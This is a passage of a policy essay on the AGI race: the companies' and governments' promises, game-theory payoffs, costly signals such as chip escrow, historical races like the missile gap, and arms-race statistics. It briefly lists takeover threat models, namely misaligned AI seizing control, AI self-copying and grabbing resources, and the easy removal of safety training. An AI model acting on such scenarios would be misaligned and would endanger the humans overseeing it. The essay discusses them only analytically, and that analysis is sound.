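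OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise binds OpenAI only loosely, because OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival shares its values. If Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027 is right, some developer may already be within that two-year window, yet OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing.

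Some of OpenAI's conduct fits the charter well. In 2017 Musk demanded a majority of the shares and initial control of a planned for-profit company. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, refused, although they badly wanted to keep working with him. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns. It later presented this cap and the promise to assist a rival as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI also offers a free version of ChatGPT, which is consistent with its promise to spread the benefits widely.

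Other conduct fits OpenAI's promises less well. It promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never delivered the compute, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. In 2025 it restructured again and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, which removed a real limit on what investors could gain from AGI. Its mission statement also lost the word "safely", as Gioino (2026) points out in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. By 2024 the statement was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Willison (2026) in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, though a shorter statement is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

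OpenAI says it turned to a for-profit structure mainly because it needed money, but competition also mattered. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. When twelve former employees opposed the later restructuring in court, OpenAI replied that the non-profit would stay and its mission would not change, according to Fortune (2025). The courts haven't settled whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the substance of his claims, according to Fortune (2026).

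In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) promises to resist the concentration of power and to work at times with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The text doesn't mention helping a rival that is ahead, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the charter, which still included the promise to step aside, was on the company's website in June. A competitor can't tell from these documents which one OpenAI would follow.

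Altman says the reason for buying huge amounts of compute while revenue is relatively small is a belief in universal prosperity. But a company that wanted to dominate its competitors would buy the same chips. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, Altman also warned that the idea of being the one to control AGI is like a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and he proposed sharing the technology widely as the solution.

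### Anthropic's reason for building what it fears

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. It builds advanced models anyway because it thinks some dangers will appear only in such models, so safety researchers need access to them. OpenAI likewise says its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models.

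The argument may be correct, but it allows a company to do almost everything that an ambitious competitor would do. In *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak objects that the argument does not address incentives. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all gain from going faster, and he argues that a claim to resist such pressure needs a much longer justification.

Anthropic has resisted pressure at least once despite serious consequences. In February 2026 it refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military access to its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. But the refusal also helped Anthropic, because some users boycotted ChatGPT and switched to Claude. Desmarais reports that by April investors valued Anthropic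 at $800 billion, about as much as OpenAI.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic has used AI to speed up its own development, kept secret much of METR's evidence about this, and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if competitors do. Amodei says the company had so far supported modest policies, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, because nothing stronger had seemed possible. He now thinks the evidence of danger is undeniable, especially since Anthropic's Mythos Preview model revealed serious cybersecurity risks.

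### What the American and Chinese governments promise

Even a company's sincere promises may not reassure a foreign government. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program was far better than any human at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). What the American and Chinese governments say about their own aims therefore matters too.

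The Trump administration makes little effort to appear benevolent towards China. It titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan promises Americans prosperity and offers American chips and models to countries that join an American-led alliance. Restrictions on chip sales to China fit the aim of winning, though the decision to sell China the H200 chip, which Trump defended as good for American jobs and taxpayers, fits it less well.

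Three days after the American plan appeared, China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan, which describes AI as a public good for humanity. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise monopolise it. Chinese companies have since published the weights of many of their best models, which fits the promise to share. But in its 2017 plan, the government aimed to lead the world in AI, and the plan included surveillance and homeland security among its purposes. The export controls that China drafted in October 2026, officially to prevent misuse, would also let the government restrict the models that Chinese companies now share.

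China gives up little by making its promise. With about a tenth of the world's compute, it benefits from rules that spread the technology, and it would benefit from them even if it planned to dominate others after catching up. The American plan shows that step 4 of the argument, the incentive to present one's effort as good for everybody, doesn't affect every actor equally, because a government that is already ahead may gain more at home by promising to win.

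### The moral case for racing

Some people want their side to win because they think its victory would make the world better. Altman and Amodei have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. On this view, a victorious democracy might leave other countries alone or help them become democratic, while an authoritarian winner might make its rule permanent. Supporters of racing add that earlier AGI would cure diseases sooner.

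Two governments can end up racing even if neither wants power for itself and both care only about the good of the world. Suppose each thinks its own victory would be worth 1 to the world, its rival's victory 0.5 and a catastrophe 0. If both hold back, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and each is equally likely to win if it is avoided, so each expects 0.675. If only one races, the risk of catastrophe rises to 15 percent, but its chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided rises to 70 percent, so it expects 0.72 and its rival expects 0.55. If both race, the risk stays at 15 percent and the odds are even again, so each expects 0.64. Each government therefore expects a better result from racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both believe that mutual restraint would be better for the world.

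If each thought its rival's victory would be worth 0.9, racing alone would yield 0.82 and mutual restraint 0.855, so they could hold back if they trusted each other. Their motives are equally unselfish in both versions, but the versions differ in how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity in their model. Rivals who sincerely believe in their own good intentions can therefore race as hard as rivals driven by ambition.

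In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the case for racing. They focus mainly on states that race out of self-interest, but argue that their objections also defeat the moral case for racing. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
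|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects five possible catastrophes. AI with the wrong goals could take over, or the people who control a well-behaved AI could use it to seize power. A rival could start a war to prevent the other side from getting AGI. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until society breaks down, or competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they lose control. Technical research on making AI follow its developers' intentions directly addresses only the first. The others require laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to develop.

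A race also weakens technical safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Safety researchers do need the most advanced models, as some argue, but they also need time to study them.

The second revision reflects doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive, since a close follower could steal models or sabotage data centres. Even after both revisions, racing in the table is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the last step, in which cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. A side should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum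 intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so this threshold is just an illustration.

They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because no rival is bound to race and a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so. Someone who sincerely distrusts the other side could still disagree. So cooperation requires each side to convince the other of its intentions, even if it is already sure of them itself.

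### How a cost can make a promise believable

Patell and Guest imagine that the United States might acquire AI powerful enough to threaten another country's survival, and examine how it could convince rivals beforehand that it wouldn't use AI that way. They call this policy "restraint." Its purpose is to protect the United States from a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

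A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. Private assurances are usually too easy to give to achieve this. A costly signal is an action that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. James Fearon described two kinds in 1997, tying hands and sunk costs, and the political scientist Kai Quek later distinguished four.

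| Signal | When the state pays | Does it matter whether it keeps its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would cost it its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on making AI obey published rules |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The continuing cost of that work |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Valuable assets handed to a third party |

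Suppose an aggressive American government would value dominance over China at 100, while a restrained one would gain nothing from it. Suppose also that a preventive war would reduce each side's payoff by 20, and that American domination would reduce China's by 100.

China can't use a sunk cost to tell whether it faces a restrained or an aggressive government. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate China later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one first. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration is similar, since an ambitious company might also accept an immediate loss for a better reputation.

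Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. Even the aggressive government would then keep its word, so China wouldn't need to know which government it faced. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefit from the breach. Foreign governments normally punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them might no longer need their cooperation.

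Domestic law could make a promise of restraint somewhat harder to break. For example, Congress could require its approval for any first strike, nuclear or not. But the law's wording would matter a great deal. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by autonomous weapons that ended within hours might not meet that definition.

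### A promise backed by chips

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals. Their best example is an escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Suppose the United States promised not to use AGI to threaten China's survival, and placed many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control. It could still use the chips over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Because it could still use the chips, the United States could leave them there indefinitely. If they were due back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack.

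If losing the chips would cost the United States 110 and dominance is worth 100, the promise is credible. Two things could undo it.

One is the power shift problem, in which the prize grows until it outweighs the penalty. AGI might raise the value of dominance to 300 and also make lost chips easier to replace. Even without AGI, if total American compute more than doubled each year, in line with recent chip sales, an escrow that held 30 percent of it would hold less than 15 percent a year later unless the United States kept adding chips. An American government with overwhelming military power might also take the chips back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack on China, so that the United States would have to strike both countries at once.

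The other is the type shift problem, in which leaders or their aims change. A penalty of 110 might restrain the president who agreed to the escrow but not a successor who valued dominance at 200. With the numbers above, China loses 20 from a war and 100 from domination, so it should refrain from attacking only if it puts the chance of domination at 20 percent or less. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that a government willing to break the promise came to power, the cumulative chance would be 19 percent after two years and 27 percent after three. A promise that prevented war in the first year might therefore fail to do so in the third, even if nobody had broken it. Regular diplomacy could help by giving China fresh evidence of American intentions.

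OpenAI's founders had the same worry about Musk in 2017. Musk said he didn't want to control the final AGI. Brockman and Sutskever replied that as the company approached AGI he might keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary", and that it was unwise to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive. If colleagues who knew one another well and could talk every day had these doubts, it isn't surprising that rival governments find assurances hard to believe.

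A larger escrow would be more credible but harder to get through Congress. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a scheme today, and they aren't sure it should.

### Making domination impossible

Instead of a penalty, the United States could offer what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would leave it unable to threaten its rivals' survival even if it wanted to. It might build AI that lacks the abilities needed for such an attack, or that refuses to help with one even when its operator orders it to. A believable guarantee would solve both the power shift and the type shift problems, because the size of the prize and the aims of later leaders would no longer matter.

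Nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that is guaranteed to be harmless to rivals. Developers can't reliably make AI refuse harmful requests, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training. To trust an American promise, China would have to verify that the known American systems are harmless and that there are no secret ones. Even harmless systems might help scientists invent something that could serve as a weapon, or help engineers build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee that bound every later generation of AI would also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in it.

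Guarantees may be easier to make for individual weapons. A missile could contain a lock that disables it inside another country's borders. The lock would need to determine only the missile's location, whereas a weapon that fires only in self-defence would have to recognise an attack, and both its owner and the enemy would have reason to deceive it. But such locks would reassure China only if they covered enough of the American arsenal.

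### Why doubt about dominance makes restraint easier

The calculation so far assumed that China was certain the United States would be able to dominate it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less certain. These governments may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use the advantage to destroy them.

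These doubts combine to lower the chance of domination. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so. The chance that the United States gets the advantage is then 30 percent. Suppose also that China will refrain from attacking if it puts the overall chance of domination at 20 percent or less. It can then tolerate a 67 percent chance that the United States would abuse the advantage. If it were certain that the United States would get the advantage, it could tolerate only a 20 percent chance. Modest signals of benevolence might therefore be enough for a rival that doubts the United States will get the advantage, even if they could never satisfy one that is sure of it. The signals may not have to stay credible forever either, since China might expect to catch up.

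If Chinese leaders accept Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, they will find American promises easier to believe. Claims like Aschenbrenner's, that a lead of months could be decisive, have the opposite effect. An American official who tells Congress that AGI will bring lasting military supremacy may win more money for the programme, but Chinese leaders will hear the same claim and may trust American promises less.

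Some signals of restraint could have the same effect. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons designed by AI, rivals might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon. Patell and Guest think the benefits of greater oversight would probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence that the United States was close to a decisive advantage.

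## How the belief in a race can create one

Governments can misread a rival's behaviour as easily as its promises. If American leaders wrongly conclude that China is racing to AGI and speed up their own work, the security dilemma can make that belief true, because Chinese leaders then have a reason to race. The Americans may never learn that they were wrong at first. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the rhetoric of an AI race as a risk in itself and looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation instead.

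A small but persistent overestimate of a rival's effort can keep a race going even when neither side wants to lead. Suppose the United States and China each put 100 units of effort into AGI, and each wants only to keep level. Because the work is secret, each overestimates the other's effort by 20 percent and then matches that estimate. Each puts in 120 units in the next round, 144 in the one after, and 249 after five rounds. If only the United States overestimates and China matches it accurately, effort still rises, at about half the pace.

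Secrecy makes these errors likely, because an analyst who can't see a programme has to guess its size. Planners also have reason to guess high, since underestimating a rival may lose a war, whereas overestimating it wastes money. They therefore tend to prepare for what the rival could do rather than what it will probably do. Some of the people who supply the estimates also gain from a build-up. An air force gets more missiles if the enemy seems to have many, and an AI company may avoid regulation if a foreign competitor seems close. A false alarm can be enough to start the race in a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other enough.

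### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The refugee physicist Leo Szilard helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. But *Are you really in a race?* recounts that the German authorities decided against a large bomb project in 1942. Most of the American work took place after that decision, under the Manhattan Project, which the US Army formed that summer when it took over the existing American effort. The project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

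In November 1944, American intelligence officers captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg and found strong evidence that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because the original reason for it had gone, but almost everybody else stayed. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, the first test followed on 16 July, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then the project's leaders had other aims, chiefly to end the war with Japan, and some officials also hoped for an advantage over the Soviet Union.

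The American atomic bomb project started a race with the Soviet Union rather than with Germany, which never responded to it. American secrecy contributed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He concluded that the missing authors were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one too. Soviet spies supplied much better evidence, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

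### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite. At the end of that year, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles in the early 1960s. They had photographs of only part of the country, so they relied heavily on what they thought Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such forecasts by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. But in 1958 Soviet leaders decided against a build-up, according to *Are you really in a race?*

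John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later recalled that in August 1961 the head of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command believed the Soviet Union already had 1,000 intercontinental missiles. A month later, the intelligence agencies used pictures from the first spy satellites to estimate that it had 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union turned out to have four missiles, while the United States had about 40. Each military service had tended to give estimates that favored its own budget. The Air Force, which would get the new American missiles, gave high ones, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones.

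The discovery didn't stop the American build-up, which reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Soviet leaders really were far behind. They sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, then built intercontinental ones so fast that they overtook the United States in number around 1970. The American build-up had given them a strong motive, though they also had others.

American intelligence has also underestimated rivals, so these two cases don't show that fears of a race are usually exaggerated. In 1949 it thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the atomic bomb in mid-1953, about four years later than it did. After signing the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers, and Western governments learned its true scale only from defectors.

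### American alarm about China

According to Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials began to see AGI as a contest with China in 2021 and 2022, when a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular. Members of both parties have since adopted this view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing of May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

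*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, contains the most explicit official call for a race. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. It wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for AI equipment, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But the commission's key findings on Chinese AI, which cover economic growth, military uses, chips, cloud computing, models and data, do not include a Chinese AGI project. The Manhattan Project is also a poor comparison for a race, because much of its work came after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb.

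*Two Loops* (2026), a later paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own researchers, describes a different kind of competitor. It argues that China spreads open models through its factories and gathers industrial data from their use, an approach that depends less and less on having the best chips. In August, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require a report on China's AI power within 180 days. Congress has been urged to outpace China, but the bill's sponsors evidently think it still needs a better picture of its rival.

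In autumn 2026, Donald Trump mostly described AI as a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his September declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that America was ahead of China and would stay there. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Chinese officials could easily see a task force under an intelligence chief as preparation for a security contest, though a government worried about AI's dangers might set up the same body. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington is not racing consistently, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

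### Who gains from the alarm

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how technology companies have used the Chinese threat, and one of the four summarises the research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

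Companies and lobbyists have since used the race with China to argue against regulation and for government support. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited the need to beat it as a reason for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws, lobbyists and advertisements used the same argument, according to Lawfare. Defence contractors can gain directly. Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, was run by Alexandr Wang when he told Congress that China was outspending America on AI three to one.

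Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter chip controls so that China doesn't get powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes money from exports, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's view of how to win suits its business so well that officials should be wary of relying on any of them for an account of what China is doing.

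Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's missile estimates fit that pattern. Still, the warnings about China may be true even if companies profit from them. Some of the people who give these warnings have no contracts to win, and the companies' motives are not evidence of Beijing's motives.

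### China's plans, spending and aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes from the Chinese evidence that the story of a race for lasting dominance is largely an American invention. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He sees the existing race to AGI as mainly one between American companies.

China's official plans mostly support him. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to lead the world in AI, with a target of an industry worth about $150 billion by 2030. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition. But $150 billion is less than a quarter of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, a modest target for anyone expecting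 AGI to transform the world economy.

China's State Council published an "AI+" plan in August 2025 that focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The five-year plan of March 2026, the first since ChatGPT's release, commits the government only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a translator may render a remark about versatile software as one about matching the human mind.

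Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend far less than its American counterparts. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) compared its plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. He also said that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want AI to strengthen manufacturing, health care, research and government. According to Transformer, by spring 2026 Beijing had made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state AGI project would need to do.

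Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than Silicon Valley does. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks it must be able to act in the physical world.

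China's national committee for cybersecurity standards also listed, in its AI safety framework of September 2024, the danger that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from humans. A government that fears this has a reason to hold back, but the framework is weak evidence that China would, since Amodei and Musk have similar fears and are building the technology anyway.

### The case that China is competing, openly or in secret

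The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that studies China, interprets the same plans very differently in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). It notes that the 2017 plan already included theory for "general artificial intelligence", and that Beijing and several provinces have had their own AGI initiatives since 2020. It argues that the Communist Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and expects each to help the other. If so, evidence that China is pursuing adoption would not count against a bid for AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET at Georgetown University, likewise treats the city's experiments with AI in real-world settings as part of a Chinese effort to reach general AI.

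Jamestown also thinks the AI+ plan contains targets linked to AGI, while Transformer says the plan doesn't mention AGI. Both can be right only if Jamestown is counting goals for stronger models as steps towards AGI. Those goals may be such steps, but a government that only wanted better factory software would set them too.

Xi Jinping has spoken more directly about leading in AI than about AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that in October 2018 he told the party's leaders to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China programme worth one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) and a Reuters report that the authorities have told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026) accepts that the superpowers are racing and sees a second, equally uncontrolled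 race among the companies.

China would also have good reason to hide an AGI project, because it depends on foreign chips and equipment, and an open bid would probably bring tighter American export controls. Chinese history gives reason to distrust public statements. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946, decided to build one in 1955 and had it by 1964.

CNAS takes a position between the two camps. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. That seems the best reading of the public evidence. If so, Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" may have been accurate about 2024 but could be out of date by 2027, particularly if American policy changes Chinese thinking.

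There are signs that the belief in a race has already helped create one, though mostly in chips. American controls spurred a Chinese chip drive that Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program". He says Chinese chips reached 41 percent of the domestic AI market in 2025, up from a small share before 2023. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of controls and countermeasures a snowball effect, and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Belief in a race can also weaken advocates of caution in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan to win the race made it very hard to argue for safety rules at home.

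### What evidence could settle the question

Failing to find a secret project is weak evidence that none exists unless the search would probably have found one. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China has a hidden AGI project, looks for it and finds nothing. If the search would miss such a project 70 percent of the time, the analyst should still put the chance at 32 percent. If it would miss one only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to 6 percent. Analysts therefore learn most from looking for things that are hard to hide.

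Large amounts of compute are harder to hide or fake than speeches and research ideas. China has only about a tenth of the world's compute, so a secret project on the scale of the largest American ones would take so many chips from Chinese companies that their services and new models would suffer. But a small team with a much more efficient method would be far harder to detect.

| What to watch | If China is trying to reach AGI first | If it mainly wants to spread AI | Signs so far |
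|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic compute | The state concentrates it in one or two laboratories | Many companies and provinces share it | No concerted move to centralise |
| Foreign chips | Beijing takes all it can get | Beijing limits them to help its own chipmakers | Officials at first obstructed H20 and H200 purchases |
| Best models | Laboratories keep them secret | Laboratories publish them | Many are open, but draft export rules could change that |
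| Researchers | The state restricts travel and publication | They travel and publish freely | Warnings against American travel, but many published papers |
| Official targets | Dates and budgets for AGI | Dates and budgets for adoption | Adoption targets, and a promise to "explore" AGI |

Beijing's reluctance to accept foreign chips is probably the best clue to its views on AGI. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought it would be decisive, would be unlikely to turn away the best hardware on offer. This suggests that Beijing either expects AGI later or doubts that it will be decisive. The lack of centralised compute is harder to interpret, because a country that wants AGI but lacks the chips for it may look much like one that doesn't want it. If Chinese chip production grows quickly, Beijing's use of the extra supply will be better evidence than its current plans.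 The travel warnings could reflect a secret programme, or just a fear that American companies will hire Chinese engineers or that American police will arrest them.

A Chinese analyst who applied the same tests to the United States would find that a few companies hold most of the compute, closely guard their best models, and have chief executives who name AGI as their goal. The analyst might reasonably conclude that America was racing, even if its government had no AGI project of its own.

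CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. This could correct false beliefs about a rival's progress, as satellites did for the missile gap. CNAS also recommends an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese officials who learned of those preparations would have good reason to believe that the race was real.

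## When fear of falling behind could lead to war

Stopping a rival's AGI project could mean attacking it. Political scientists have debated since the 1970s whether arms races in general lead to war, and have also developed a theory of why a state might attack a rival that has not yet harmed it.

### The record of past arms races

Most of the argument about whether arms races lead to war began with a count by Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre applied to AI. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace calculated how fast each side had been arming and multiplied the two rates, so the result would be high only if both had armed quickly at the same time. By this measure, 28 of the disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

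Other researchers couldn't reproduce the index and suspected that it also picked up build-ups by one side alone. Much of the evidence came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into a separate war for each pair of enemies. In a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) adjusted the method, looked again at major-power disputes between 1816 and 1970, and found that the link almost disappeared. But in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes and found a link every time, even without the contested pairs from the world wars.

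The table shows one of Sample's many counts. The last row uses newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals, and its measure of build-ups is still provisional.

| Count | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
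| Newer data | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's percentages are closer than their conclusions suggest. Diehl had only 13 arms races, so the gap between 23 and 12 percent could easily be chance. Sample had four times as many. The larger counts suggest that a dispute is roughly three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came before it. Even so, about three quarters of the disputes that followed arms races ended without war.

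None of this shows that the arms races caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that the link might be direct, indirect or spurious. Bitter enemies are more likely both to arm and to fight, and a government that expects a war will arm for it. Suppose bitter enemies have 100 disputes, 40 of them during arms races, and 25 percent become wars whether or not there is an arms race. Milder rivals have 400 disputes, 20 of them during arms races, and 5 percent become wars either way. Across both groups, 18 percent of the disputes during arms races become wars, compared with 8 percent of the others. These rates are much like those in the real data, even though arms races cause no wars in this example.

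The counts could also miss wars that arms races prevented. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, point out that earlier studies could not separate the effect of arms races on escalation from their effect on deterrence. If an arms race deters two states from starting a dispute, that dispute never enters the data. Suppose a group of rivals would have 50 disputes without arms races, and five would become wars. With arms races, they might avoid all but the ten most serious disputes, of which three would become wars. The share of disputes that become wars would rise from 10 to 30 percent, even though the number of wars fell from five to three.

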